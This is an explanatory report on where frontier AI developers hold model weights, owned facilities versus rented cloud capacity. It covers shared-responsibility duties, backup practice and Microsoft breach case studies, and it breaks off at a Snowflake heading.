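# Where to hold frontier AI model weights: the developer's own facilities or a third-party cloud

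## Model weights and the places they can be kept

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The company that trains the model, called the developer, starts with billions or trillions of roughly random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the model writes usable text or code. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough hardware can then run the model, even without the developer's consent.

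The developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have to decide whether to keep the weights on machines that they own and guard themselves or on machines that belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity. For some twenty years, other businesses have similarly argued over whether to run their software on-premises (on their own machines in a building they control) or to buy it as a service and let the supplier hold the data.

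### What weights are and how much room they take

In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) describes weights as massive matrices, which are very large tables of numbers. To answer a question, the software turns the user's words into lists of numbers and multiplies them through one table after another to predict the next fragment of text. It repeats this pass for each later fragment. Engineers call running the model for users "inference". Each pass needs all or a large share of the weights, and AI chips calculate so fast that fetching the weights from a disk every time would leave the processors idle. The weights therefore have to be in the fast memory beside the processor.

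During training, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error, calculates how to change each weight to reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly before starting the next batch. Chip memory has to hold the weights, the proposed changes and, with the usual methods, one or two running averages for each weight, so training needs several times as much memory as inference. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, to ordinary storage so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Many copies of the weights can therefore exist before the model has any customers.

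The size of a copy in bytes is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bits each one takes, divided by eight. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take one trillion bytes, or about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. At 16 bits they take two terabytes, and at 4 bits half a terabyte.

Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill thirteen of them. An operator would more likely spread the weights over two servers of eight chips each, to leave memory for users' conversations. At that rate, 100,000 chips serving one model hold about 6,000 copies of it at once. An archive copy can be kept in a safe, but the working copies have to be where the chips are. Researchers at some developers also still had weights on their own hardware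 and laptops as of May 2025, according to Thiergart, who expected the practice to shrink.

### Theft, tampering and loss

Security engineers sort the things that can go wrong under confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only people the developer has approved can read the weights. It fails when a thief copies them. Thiergart worries about the lost investment, but also that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer no longer has any say over who uses the model or for what.

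Integrity means that nobody changes the weights without permission. An intruder could violate it, for example, by tampering with a model or its training data so that the model performs slightly worse. Thiergart argues that such sabotage could set a developer back substantially if the effect were gradual and hard to detect. Thiergart also argues that a rival country with equally good models would still have a motive for sabotage, even though it would have less reason to steal.

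Availability means that the developer can use the weights when it needs them. A developer can lose availability if a fire destroys the only copy of the weights, or if its cloud providers keep the machines it needs to run them for their own use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of the second risk in its S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its computing capacity, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

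These aims pull against one another. A second copy in another city protects against the fire and gives a thief another place to try.

### Six kinds of location

The table is ordered from most developer control to least. Administering a machine means having the highest software privileges on it, enough to install programs, change settings and read what is in memory.

| Location | Who owns the machines | Who can touch them | Who administers them |
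|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own building | Developer | Developer's staff, and contractors it lets in | Developer |
| Colocation | Developer | Developer's staff; the landlord's guards and technicians can reach the room | Developer; the landlord runs doors, power and cooling |
| Rented bare metal | Provider | Provider's staff | Developer, from the operating system upwards; provider below that |
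| Rented virtual servers | Provider | Provider's staff | Provider runs the layer that divides the machine; developer runs what is inside its share |
| Model service run by the provider | Provider | Provider's staff | Provider, within limits agreed with the developer |
| Customer's premises | Customer or its supplier | Customer's staff | Customer, sometimes jointly with the developer |

In colocation, the developer puts its own machines in a data centre that another company runs, usually inside a locked cage. This resembles having its own building, except that the other company hires the guards and electricians, who work a few metres from the weights.

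A developer can also rent the machines as bare metal or virtual servers, both of which are sold as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). With bare metal, the customer gets whole physical servers to itself and installs its own operating system, with no provider software running underneath. The provider can still open the case, and it usually keeps a small management controller on each board that lets its staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. With virtual servers, the provider runs a program called a hypervisor that splits one physical machine into several apparent ones. The hypervisor sits below the customer's operating system and, in an ordinary configuration, can read everything in the customer's memory. Other customers may share the machine, so the developer also depends on tenant isolation, the barriers that keep one cloud customer from reaching another's data.

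In a model service, the cloud provider runs the model and the provider's own customers pay for the answers. Amazon's Bedrock offers Anthropic's Claude models this way. According to Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Anthropic is the legal seller and sets the terms of use, while Amazon bills customers, supplies the machines, and takes an infrastructure fee plus a share of the revenue. They write that, ideally, the cloud company can run the model with no access to the weights, or very limited access. How close a provider comes to this ideal depends on how the two companies build the service. The developer gains customers, and capacity without a multi-year contract, but the arrangement costs more and gives the developer less control over the machines. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks who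 owns and uses AI chips, cautions in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that a developer may lack operational control over this capacity and so be unable to switch it to research.

A customer's premises come last because the developer may have no employees there. A bank or ministry that refuses to send its data out can ask to run the model on its own site. The developer then has to give a complete working copy to people it did not hire, in a building it cannot inspect at will.

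### Ownership, custody and the power to stop copying

"Control" of model weights can mean legal ownership, custody, or the ability to prevent or detect copying. A developer can have any one of these without the others.

Legal ownership of model weights hardly depends on where they are stored. Anthropic owns Claude's weights whether they are in its own office or in an Amazon data centre, and this can be written into a contract. Ownership lets a developer sue a thief, but it does little to help recover a stolen copy once that copy has spread.

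Custody is physical and technical possession of a copy of the weights. A developer that keeps the copy in its own building has sole custody. If it uses rented machines, it shares custody with the provider, whose staff can access the hardware. If it places the copy in a model service or on a customer's premises, most of the custody passes to the other party.

The ability to prevent or detect copying comes from specific measures: locks, encryption and control of the keys, caps on how much data can leave the network, and logs that somebody reads. Custody makes these measures easier to install but does not guarantee them. A company with both ownership and custody might never learn that a researcher with the weights on a laptop copied them over a weekend. But a cloud provider can store encrypted weights for years without being able to read them if only the developer holds the key. That protection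 is harder to maintain when the weights are loaded into chip memory for use, because chips ordinarily calculate on unencrypted numbers. Advocates of using the developer's own facilities tend to assume that custody brings the power to stop copying, and a large part of a developer's task is to find out how far that is true.

### Who owns and who rents in 2026

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI calculates that the largest general cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

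Two of those five, Google and Meta, train frontier models themselves. Google probably owns more AI capacity than any other firm, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about half of that capacity in 2025. Meta held around 10% of the world total and divided it between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, also uses the data centres of its parent company, SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips, Meta's laboratory about 1.0 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The margins of error for Google and Meta are wide.

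Even companies that own their data centers also rent computing capacity from others or lease it out. Starting in late 2025, Meta signed contracts to rent capacity from Google ($10 billion over six years), CoreWeave ($14.2 billion through 2031) and Nebius ($3 billion over five years), and reportedly from Oracle. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, newer providers whose main business is renting out AI chips. SpaceX now leases out capacity too. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases, including reported deals with Anthropic and Google, among the reasons SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion. Renting chips does not prove that a company keeps frontier weights on them, since Google and Meta have many other uses for the capacity.

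According to Epoch AI, cloud partners owned virtually all of the computing hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million.

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In August 2026 OpenAI also signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first capacity should arrive in 2028. Two months before the signing, Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, had already described the deal as sealing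 OpenAI's shift from building to renting. OpenAI expects the campus to need 2,500 long-term maintenance workers. Many of them will presumably not be OpenAI employees, since SB Energy will operate the site, so the column "who can touch them" may cover many people outside OpenAI.

Anthropic rents computing capacity from more providers. Forlini lists deals with SpaceX, besides those with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029 on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Epoch AI also lists CoreWeave. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) covers a reported six-year contract with Nscale, a London start-up with a campus in West Virginia. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic, which had roughly 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its sole or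 main user.

A newer programme, Anthropic Direct, is harder to classify. Forlini describes it as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centres, yet outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, manage the sites and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the first site began running this year and that the S-1 lists the start-up Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Anthropic (2025) had announced sites with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, custom-built for its workloads. In August 2026 it added Theseus Infrastructure, a company set up to develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. GIC, Singapore's sovereign investor, and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus, with Anthropic as anchor tenant (Macquarie, 2026).

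None of these arrangements counts as the developer's own building as the table defines it, because Anthropic leases the chips and someone else operates the site. A dedicated facility removes the other tenants, and it may give Anthropic more say in choosing the locks and vetting the technicians. How much security it adds depends on who holds administrator rights and who employs the on-site staff, which the rent and the length of the lease don't determine. Anthropic's spending shows that it is far from owning its facilities. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

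### The question for a developer

Does a developer gain more from direct control of the machines, or from the security staff and experience of a large provider?

The first argument for a developer keeping weights in its own facilities is that fewer insiders are involved. A developer that rents from a cloud provider still has its own employees who need access to the weights for their work, and it adds the provider's insiders to them. The provider may also be a rival. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it as well as supplying it, investing in it and buying its products, and that they may "gain insight" into its business that could inform their own strategies. That warning concerned commercial information, not theft of weights, but it shows why a developer might not want these companies holding its main asset.

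Large cloud providers have guarded buildings, vetted technicians and patched servers at great scale for many years, and a young company that takes over those duties may do them worse. Thiergart's judgment in May 2025 that frontier developers were not yet secure against a state that made them a priority target gives this concern some support. Exclusive custody is worth little if the developer's own staff fail to keep the weights secure. The better choice therefore depends on whether the provider's skill at these tasks outweighs the risk from the extra people and software it brings, and the answer may differ for an archive copy, a training run and a service with thousands of working copies.

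Developers have to decide early where to hold their model weights. Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, so the access rights it negotiates now will apply to models it has not trained yet.

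## Who is responsible for security and backups on premises and in the cloud

A company that runs its own servers is responsible for all of their security. When it uses a cloud provider, the two divide the duties, which the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider handles the physical layers if the customer rents servers (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) and nearly everything if the customer buys finished software, such as browser-based email (software as a service, or SaaS). Amazon Web Services' *Shared Responsibility Model* describes the provider's part as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud.

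### The duties one by one

Responsibility for the building and the hardware is the easiest to assign. A company with its own server room pays for the locks, the cooling and the replacement disks. A cloud provider takes care of these for its customers under both IaaS and SaaS, and most customers never see the site.

Patching means installing the fixes that software makers publish for flaws. On premises, the customer patches everything. Under IaaS, AWS patches its own infrastructure, including the hypervisor, while the customer patches the guest operating system (the one running in its rented share of the machine) and any application it installs there. A SaaS provider patches the operating system and the application too, so the customer patches only its own laptops and phones.

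Network duties are split less clearly. AWS runs the physical network and supplies a firewall, but the IaaS customer writes its rules and is at fault for leaving a server open to the whole internet. A SaaS provider secures the network around its application, and the customer looks after the connection in its own offices.

In every arrangement, the customer controls identity and access: who has an account, how they prove who they are, and what each of them may open. The customer also handles more of the configuration than many people expect. An IaaS customer configures operating systems, databases and storage. A SaaS customer has fewer settings, but one of them may determine whether any employee can share a folder with outsiders.

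Responsibility for data means deciding what to store, how long to keep it and whether to encrypt it. Microsoft's Azure terms make the customer "solely responsible for the content of all Customer Data". Under software as a service (SaaS), who is responsible for backing up data and restoring it from those backups depends on what caused the loss.

| Duty | On premises | IaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
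| Building | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Patching | Customer | Provider up to the hypervisor; customer above it | Provider; customer for its own devices |
| Network | Customer | Provider runs it; customer sets the firewall rules | Provider; customer for its own offices |
| Identity and access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Configuration | Customer | Customer, for everything it installs | Customer, for the settings it can change |
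| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Backup | Customer | Customer | Provider against its own failures; customer against its own mistakes |
| Recovery | Customer | Customer | Same split as backup |

The division of responsibility varies between cloud services, so the US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) tells organisations to work out their duties for each service they use.

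### What stays with the customer, and why customers misread it

According to Microsoft, the customer is always responsible for its data, its endpoints (staff laptops and phones), its accounts, and access management. The NSA gives nearly the same list. The provider cannot take these over because it cannot know who should see what. If an employee with a valid account deletes a folder or sends it to a competitor, the command looks legitimate to the provider. The NSA says cloud platforms "do what they're told" without anyone at the provider checking. It adds that providers are not responsible for detecting an intrusion that a customer's mistake made possible.

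The NSA also warns that customers often overestimate what the provider does, and so fail to act themselves. *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services* (Sisodia and Khan, 2022) cites a 2020 Oracle and KPMG report in which only 18% of respondents said they completely understood their responsibilities for every type of cloud service. Complete understanding is a demanding standard, and Oracle sells cloud services. TechTarget's *SaaS shared responsibility model* cites a 2024 Gatepoint Research survey in which 58% of executives said they use Microsoft to back up their SaaS data. TechTarget treats this as a false assumption, though some of those executives may have meant the backup product that Microsoft sells separately.

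Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "data" in the table. Responsibility for data includes recovering it when it is lost, though the phrase suggests legal ownership. The division of responsibility also varies between services, so a firm that uses twenty services has twenty slightly different sets of duties. On premises, the same IT department had every duty, so nobody had to learn how they were divided.

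### Keeping a service running and restoring what a customer deleted

A large SaaS provider keeps several live copies of each customer's data in different places. If one data centre loses power, another takes over, and users may not notice. But every live copy receives every change, including harmful ones, so a folder that an employee deletes soon disappears from all of them. A backup is a copy of the data from an earlier time, so the deletion does not affect it.

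Microsoft tells customers that the disaster-recovery copies in Microsoft 365, its email and office suite, hold only the current state of the content. In a separate post, it says that it handles failures in its own service, but customers have to prepare for ransomware (malicious software used to encrypt files and demand payment) and mistaken deletions on their side.

Recycle bins protect customers against some data loss. According to TechTarget, Microsoft keeps deleted email for 14 days, or up to 30 if the customer extends the period, and deleted files for 93 days. An employee who notices a missing folder four months after it was deleted can no longer recover it this way.

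The contracts divide responsibility the same way. In the April 2025 edition of its data terms for business customers, Microsoft (2025) promises to make recoverable copies of data at least once a week, unless the data hasn't changed, and to store copies away from the main equipment. Its recovery procedures are "designed to attempt to reconstruct" data in its state before the loss. So Microsoft does keep copies, contrary to what some backup advertising implies, but it does not guarantee that it can recover the data. Microsoft (2026) has since replaced that edition, most recently in November 2026.

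Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, which covers both its cloud platform and its office suite, makes the customer responsible for "backing up or retaining copies" of its data as appropriate. If a customer deletes something and can no longer recover it, Google treats the deletion as an instruction to erase the data from its own systems within 180 days, so it must destroy copies that the customer may later want back. For rented servers, AWS (2026) requires customers to secure and back up their own content.

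Atlassian, which sells the project-tracking software Jira and the document system Confluence, uses its backups to recover from its own failures but not to reverse a customer's destructive changes, such as a deleted project or a script that overwrites the wrong fields. After a failure, it aims to restore service within six hours and lose no more than one hour of data. In April 2022, when an outage cut off 775 customers, Atlassian recovered all but the last few minutes of their data. For customers who need to reverse their own changes, it sells a backup add-on, available on its two higher-priced plans. According to Atlassian's *Restore app data from backup*, only backups from the previous 30 days can be restored, and only into an application that contains no user data.

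Much of the writing on this subject comes from companies that sell backups. AvePoint's *The Microsoft 365 Shared Responsibility Model Explained* (2026) assigns backup and recovery to the customer outright. Veeam argues that recycle bins offer only limited, short-term recovery, and Sophos' *Backup & Recovery for Microsoft 365* has the heading "Microsoft Won't Recover Your Data". These sellers are broadly right about customers' own deletions, but some sellers cite the wrong document. Axcient's *Microsoft Services Agreement* quotes Microsoft's recommendation that users "regularly backup" their content, which comes from a contract that covers consumer products, as its opening lines state (Microsoft, 2025). In *Help*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, Tony Redmond pointed out this mistake, and Ziauddin (2021) then asked for any document in which Microsoft accepts responsibility for backing up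 business email.

Providers also have a financial interest in leaving duties with their customers, because they can charge for help with them. Microsoft charges $0.15 per gigabyte per month for its backup product, and Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, paid $1.9 billion in 2024 for the backup company Own.

### The 3-2-1 rule

The usual advice on backups is the 3-2-1 rule, which the photographer Peter Krogh introduced in a 2005 book on managing digital photographs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The 3-2-1 backup rule*. *Data Backup Options* describes the rule as keeping three copies of any important file (the original and two backups) on two different types of media, with one copy away from the home or office. With three copies, the file survives if two fail. Two types of media protect against a fault that ruins every disk of one kind, and the distant copy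 survives a fire.

The rule needs some interpretation for SaaS, where the test is whether a single event could destroy every copy. Microsoft already keeps its live copies on several machines in several places, so by a simple count a customer meets most of the rule without doing anything, but one delete command can erase them all. With SaaS, a stolen administrator account or a mistaken command is more likely than a fire to destroy every copy.

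Rewind's *Who protects your Jira and Confluence data in Atlassian Cloud* revises the usual backup rule to three copies in two cloud locations, with one copy independent of the SaaS provider. Rewind sells that independent copy, but its reasoning holds regardless. Microsoft argues instead for keeping backups inside the same Microsoft 365 boundary as the originals, as its own product does. It says that copying large volumes back from a remote store can take weeks or months, while its product restores them within hours. The product also blocks changes to existing backups and gives customers 90 days to reverse a decision to delete them. A firm that can afford both could use the provider's backup for fast recovery and keep a small independent copy of whatever it could not operate without.

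Customers cannot always keep backups in their own storage. Atlassian used to let customers use their own Amazon storage for this, but it has closed the option to new users.

### The case for control

*Guidelines on Security and Privacy in Public Cloud Computing* (Grance and Jansen, 2011), written for NIST, the US standards agency, is an early official guide to what an organisation should consider before it moves data to a public cloud. flyingpenguin's blog post on the guide, *NIST SP800-144*, lists its arguments, which have changed little since 2011: benefits such as specialised staff and stronger platforms, and risks such as shared machines and loss of control.

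Sisodia and Khan, who audit IT at a medical device company rather than sell servers or cloud space, point out that public-cloud customers have no control over the hypervisor or network equipment. They consider this a high risk for some organisations in defence, banking and technology. They also warn that one flaw in the shared infrastructure could expose every customer on it. An organisation can avoid both risks by using its own machines or a private cloud that serves only it, but it then pays the full cost and needs staff to maintain the system continuously.

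Jurisdiction is another reason to keep the weights on premises, because a company that owns its building knows which country's courts have authority over the machines. Google reserves the right to process data in any country where it or its subcontractors have facilities, unless it has made a specific commitment on location. The argument is weaker against AWS, which lets the customer choose the region and commits not to move the data elsewhere unless the law requires it.

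Customers also depend on terms that the supplier can change. AWS can amend its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website, and can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft cut its notice period from six months to 30 days for giving new AI subcontractors access to customer data.

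Owning the servers does not end this dependence. Microsoft stopped supporting all older versions of Exchange, its email server software, on October 14, 2025. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Microsoft Exchange Server Security Best Practices* (2025), that left one supported version for customers who run it themselves. Customers on older versions had to upgrade, switch to another product or go without patches.

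Over time, a firm that outsources its systems can also lose the skill to run them. Petri's *Security and Privacy in Public Cloud Computing*, a commentary on the NIST guidelines, argues that such a firm trains its IT staff less, and so has to rely more on the provider's expertise each year. If this is right, the decision to outsource is hard to reverse, because the people who could have run the servers will have left.

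### The case for the provider

Microsoft argues that organisations with their own data centres probably fail to meet some of their responsibilities because they lack money and staff, and that attackers exploit the gaps. A cloud provider spreads the cost of specialists over many customers. When a flaw appears, its engineers can patch the whole service, whereas thousands of separate firms would each have to find time to patch their own systems. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, but agencies without one also make it.

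*Cyber Guidance for Small Businesses*, from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, acknowledges that nobody can say categorically that the cloud is more secure. But it urges every business with its own mail and file servers to move them to a cloud service as soon as possible, because CISA has repeatedly seen organisations of all sizes fail to keep up with the work of running such servers. In late 2025, CISA official Nick Andersen still recommended that organisations consider cloud email instead of hosting their own, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance to Bolster Microsoft Exchange Security*.

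All of this concerns email and files, which are software as a service (SaaS). Albright, a security engineer at REN-ISAC, which shares threat information among universities, judges that office software from a large provider is almost always more secure than the same software on premises. Albright thinks an application that the customer runs on rented servers is "probably not" more secure, unless the customer has paid for training or new staff. The provider takes over physical security, the hypervisor and parts of the network, but the customer still does the rest of the work. A customer that keeps some systems on premises has two environments to protect.

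Most of the evidence that cloud providers handle security better comes from services in which the provider runs the software. A developer that trains and serves its models on rented machines runs its own software, so this evidence may not apply to it.

### A 500-person firm moves its email and files

Suppose a firm with 500 employees has an Exchange server and a file server in a locked room, and two administrators run them along with the rest of the firm's IT. The firm then moves its email and files to Microsoft 365.

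The firm no longer has to provide a room, power and replacement disks, or patch two servers. It also doesn't have to worry about Exchange reaching the end of its support, or about an administrator being on holiday when Microsoft announces a serious flaw. Microsoft is responsible for recovery if a disk or a whole data centre fails.

When a firm uses a cloud provider, it is still responsible for its 500 user accounts. It has to close an account on the day an employee leaves, require a second proof of identity at login, and decide who can open the payroll folder. It is also responsible for its laptops and phones, for following legal rules on how long to retain records, and for recovering anything that its staff delete or that ransomware encrypts.

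Moving to the cloud adds some duties. The old server may have been reachable only from the office, whereas anyone in the world can now try to log in to the firm's administrator account. The firm has to learn new sharing and security settings, for which CISA publishes recommended baselines, and recheck them as Microsoft changes the service. Somebody should read the notices about contract changes and new subcontractors. During the move, which may take months, the two administrators must protect both systems.

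The firm also needs a new backup arrangement, because its old tapes backed up a server that no longer exists. If each employee has 10 gigabytes of mail and 20 of files, the total is 15,000 gigabytes, and Microsoft's backup product would cost $2,250 a month, or $27,000 a year. Microsoft expects to restore 250 employees' file stores in about four hours. Keeping an independent copy with another company would cost extra.

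The move is very likely worth it for this firm, provided that someone does the new tasks it creates. The two overworked administrators no longer have to do the tasks they were most likely to neglect, and most of the new tasks are simpler.

### The same duties for a developer renting servers for its weights

A developer that rents servers is an IaaS customer, so its duties are those in the middle column of the earlier table. Patching and access each have two rows here because both companies must patch their own software and control their own staff's access. Tenant isolation, which the NSA assigns to the provider, has its own row. The last column marks where a gap could let someone obtain a full copy of the weights.

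| Duty | Who carries it | Could a gap expose a full copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Yes, if an intruder reaches a running server or an unencrypted disk |
| Hardware and its built-in software | Provider | Yes |
| Patching the hypervisor (virtual servers only) | Provider | Yes |
| Tenant isolation | Provider | Yes |
| Access by the provider's staff | Provider | Yes |
| Patching the operating system and applications | Developer | Yes |
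| Access by the developer's staff | Developer | Yes |
| Configuration | Developer | Yes, for example if a checkpoint sits in storage open to the internet |
| Data, including encryption and keys | Developer | Yes |
| Backup | Developer | Yes, since each backup is another full copy |
| Network | Provider runs it; developer sets the rules | Not alone, but it can give a thief a way in or out |
| Recovery | Developer | No; the danger is losing the weights |

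The provider alone is responsible for five of these duties, and a gap in any of them could expose everything. Tripwire's *NSA Releases Cloud Vulnerability Guidance* describes a similar division in earlier NSA advice. The customer is mainly responsible for preventing wrong settings and poor access control, while the provider is responsible for weaknesses in shared machines and in the supply chain of parts and software.

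The developer can look for gaps in the protections it is responsible for, for instance by hiring people to break in. According to the NSA, customers usually cannot test the provider's underlying infrastructure and have to rely on reports from outside assessors. The developer also cannot count on compensation to make up for this. The standard AWS agreement excludes liability for the value of a customer's content, though a developer that spends billions can presumably negotiate better terms.

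Renting relieves the developer of guarding buildings and maintaining hardware. But the developer is still responsible for the patching, access control and configuration that the 500-person firm could largely hand over or simplify, and it needs its own specialists for that work wherever the machines are. If it instead offers the model through a provider's model service, the provider takes on more of the responsibilities in the table. For its own AI services, Microsoft is responsible for the infrastructure and for hosting the model.

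The "provider" in the table can also be several companies. At OpenAI's Ohio campus, for example, one company may run the site while another owns or maintains the chips. The developer then has to find out which company employs the technician who opens the server, and whether it has a contract with that company.

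## What breaches and data losses show about the two arrangements

Microsoft's customers can run its email and document-sharing software, Exchange and SharePoint, on their own servers, or subscribe to Exchange Online and SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs. Attackers have broken into both kinds of system since 2021. Because the software is so similar, these breaches allow a fairer comparison than most.

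### Self-run Exchange servers in 2021

In early 2021 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Hafnium, believed to have links to the Chinese state, broke into Exchange servers through four zero-day flaws, for which Microsoft had not yet published a fix. The attackers needed no password, only a server whose webmail page was open to the internet. They often left a web shell, a small hidden page that let them send the server more commands later.

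Microsoft credits two outside security firms, Volexity and Dubex, with reporting parts of the attacks. Volexity's president, Steven Adair, dates the first break-ins to 6 January, according to ITPro's *‘Hundreds of thousands’ of victims in Microsoft Exchange Server attacks*. Microsoft published its fixes on 2 March, a week ahead of schedule, but by then the attackers had sped up. Verdict reports an early estimate of at least 30,000 US organisations, while Reuters put the number above 20,000. Engadget lists police departments, hospitals and banks among the victims and mentions reports of hundreds of thousands worldwide. All these figures are estimates that sources gave in the first days, before anyone had counted the victims.

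Slow patching made the damage worse. A week after the fixes came out, 100,000 of 400,000 Exchange servers worldwide still lacked them, according to Microsoft figures in a timeline by KrebsOnSecurity (2021). But for nearly two months before the release, customers had no fix to install, and Adair warned that even those who patched on the first day had a high chance of finding a web shell on their servers. Before 2 March, customers could have protected themselves only by keeping webmail off the open internet, for instance behind a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted gateway through which staff log in. Microsoft could have prevented the attack by catching the flaws in its own code. The attack did not work against Exchange Online.

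### Self-run SharePoint servers in 2025

In May 2025 a researcher broke into SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft issued patches in July, but Techzine describes them as partial, and attackers soon found a way around them. *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025), by the Dutch security company Eye Security, dates the first wave of break-ins to 17 July. The company spotted the campaign the following evening. Sophos, citing Microsoft, reports that SharePoint Online was not affected.

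The count of victims is better than for Exchange, because Eye Security scanned more than 27,000 servers across the internet. Its *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) confirms 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries, and government bodies accounted for 30% of the infections. That is about 1.5% of the servers scanned, though the true share was probably higher, since a scan finds only intruders who leave visible traces. SecurityWeek reports that a group Microsoft tentatively links to China also began installing ransomware through the same flaws on 18 July. Volunteers at the Dutch vulnerability institute DIVD (2025) searched for infected servers and contacted their owners, some of whom presumably had not known about the infection.

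As with Exchange, even a firm that had installed every July patch on the day of release was open to the new attack, because Microsoft's fix was incomplete. The intruders also copied the secret keys that a SharePoint server uses to sign data it will later trust. With those keys they could return after the owner had patched, which helps explain why the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment* (2025) warned that patching alone did not make a compromised server safe. Each owner had to replace its own keys, but a stolen key opened only the installation it came from.

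### The Microsoft signing key in 2023

Microsoft's hosted services also rely on signing keys, but one of those keys can open the accounts of many customers. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service admits anyone who presents a token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people's mailboxes.

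In May 2023 a group known as Storm-0558 began forging access tokens with a Microsoft signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, describes the failures that made this possible in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still active. A separate flaw let the business version of Exchange Online accept tokens signed with a consumer key. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

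The group used this power on 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The attacks through Exchange servers hit tens of thousands of organisations, but the smaller number here reflects the attackers' choices more than Microsoft's defences. Microsoft itself believes the group held back to avoid detection.

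The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written their own alert rule using that log. The rule had raised false alarms before, but in June 2023 the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft took ten more days to realise that someone was forging tokens. Other victims could not have detected the intrusion this way. The Commerce Department, for example, had no premium licence, so Microsoft had not collected the records of past mailbox activity that the department later requested.

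Once Microsoft understood the problem, it could fix it for every customer by cancelling the key, without anyone having to install anything. Almost immediately, it saw the group turn to phishing to regain access to the mailboxes it had lost. By contrast, 100,000 Exchange servers were still vulnerable a week after their fix came out.

Only Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, which the Board concluded "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen and nine months later had not settled on any of them. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, soon realised that it was inaccurate, and did not correct it until March 2024. This counts heavily against the assumption that a very large provider must be good at guarding its most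 important secrets, though the Board's comparison with other providers suggests that the fault was partly specific to Microsoft.

The Board's review also shows that companies face risks when they hold data on their own systems. Google's analysts linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which hackers entered Google's corporate network and stole intellectual property. In a separate incident that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, hackers working for another state reached some of Microsoft's source code. Both companies kept their secrets on systems they controlled, with security staffs that few AI developers could match. Both incidents resemble the theft of model weights more closely than a break-in at a small firm's mail server does.

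### Stolen passwords at Snowflake in 2024

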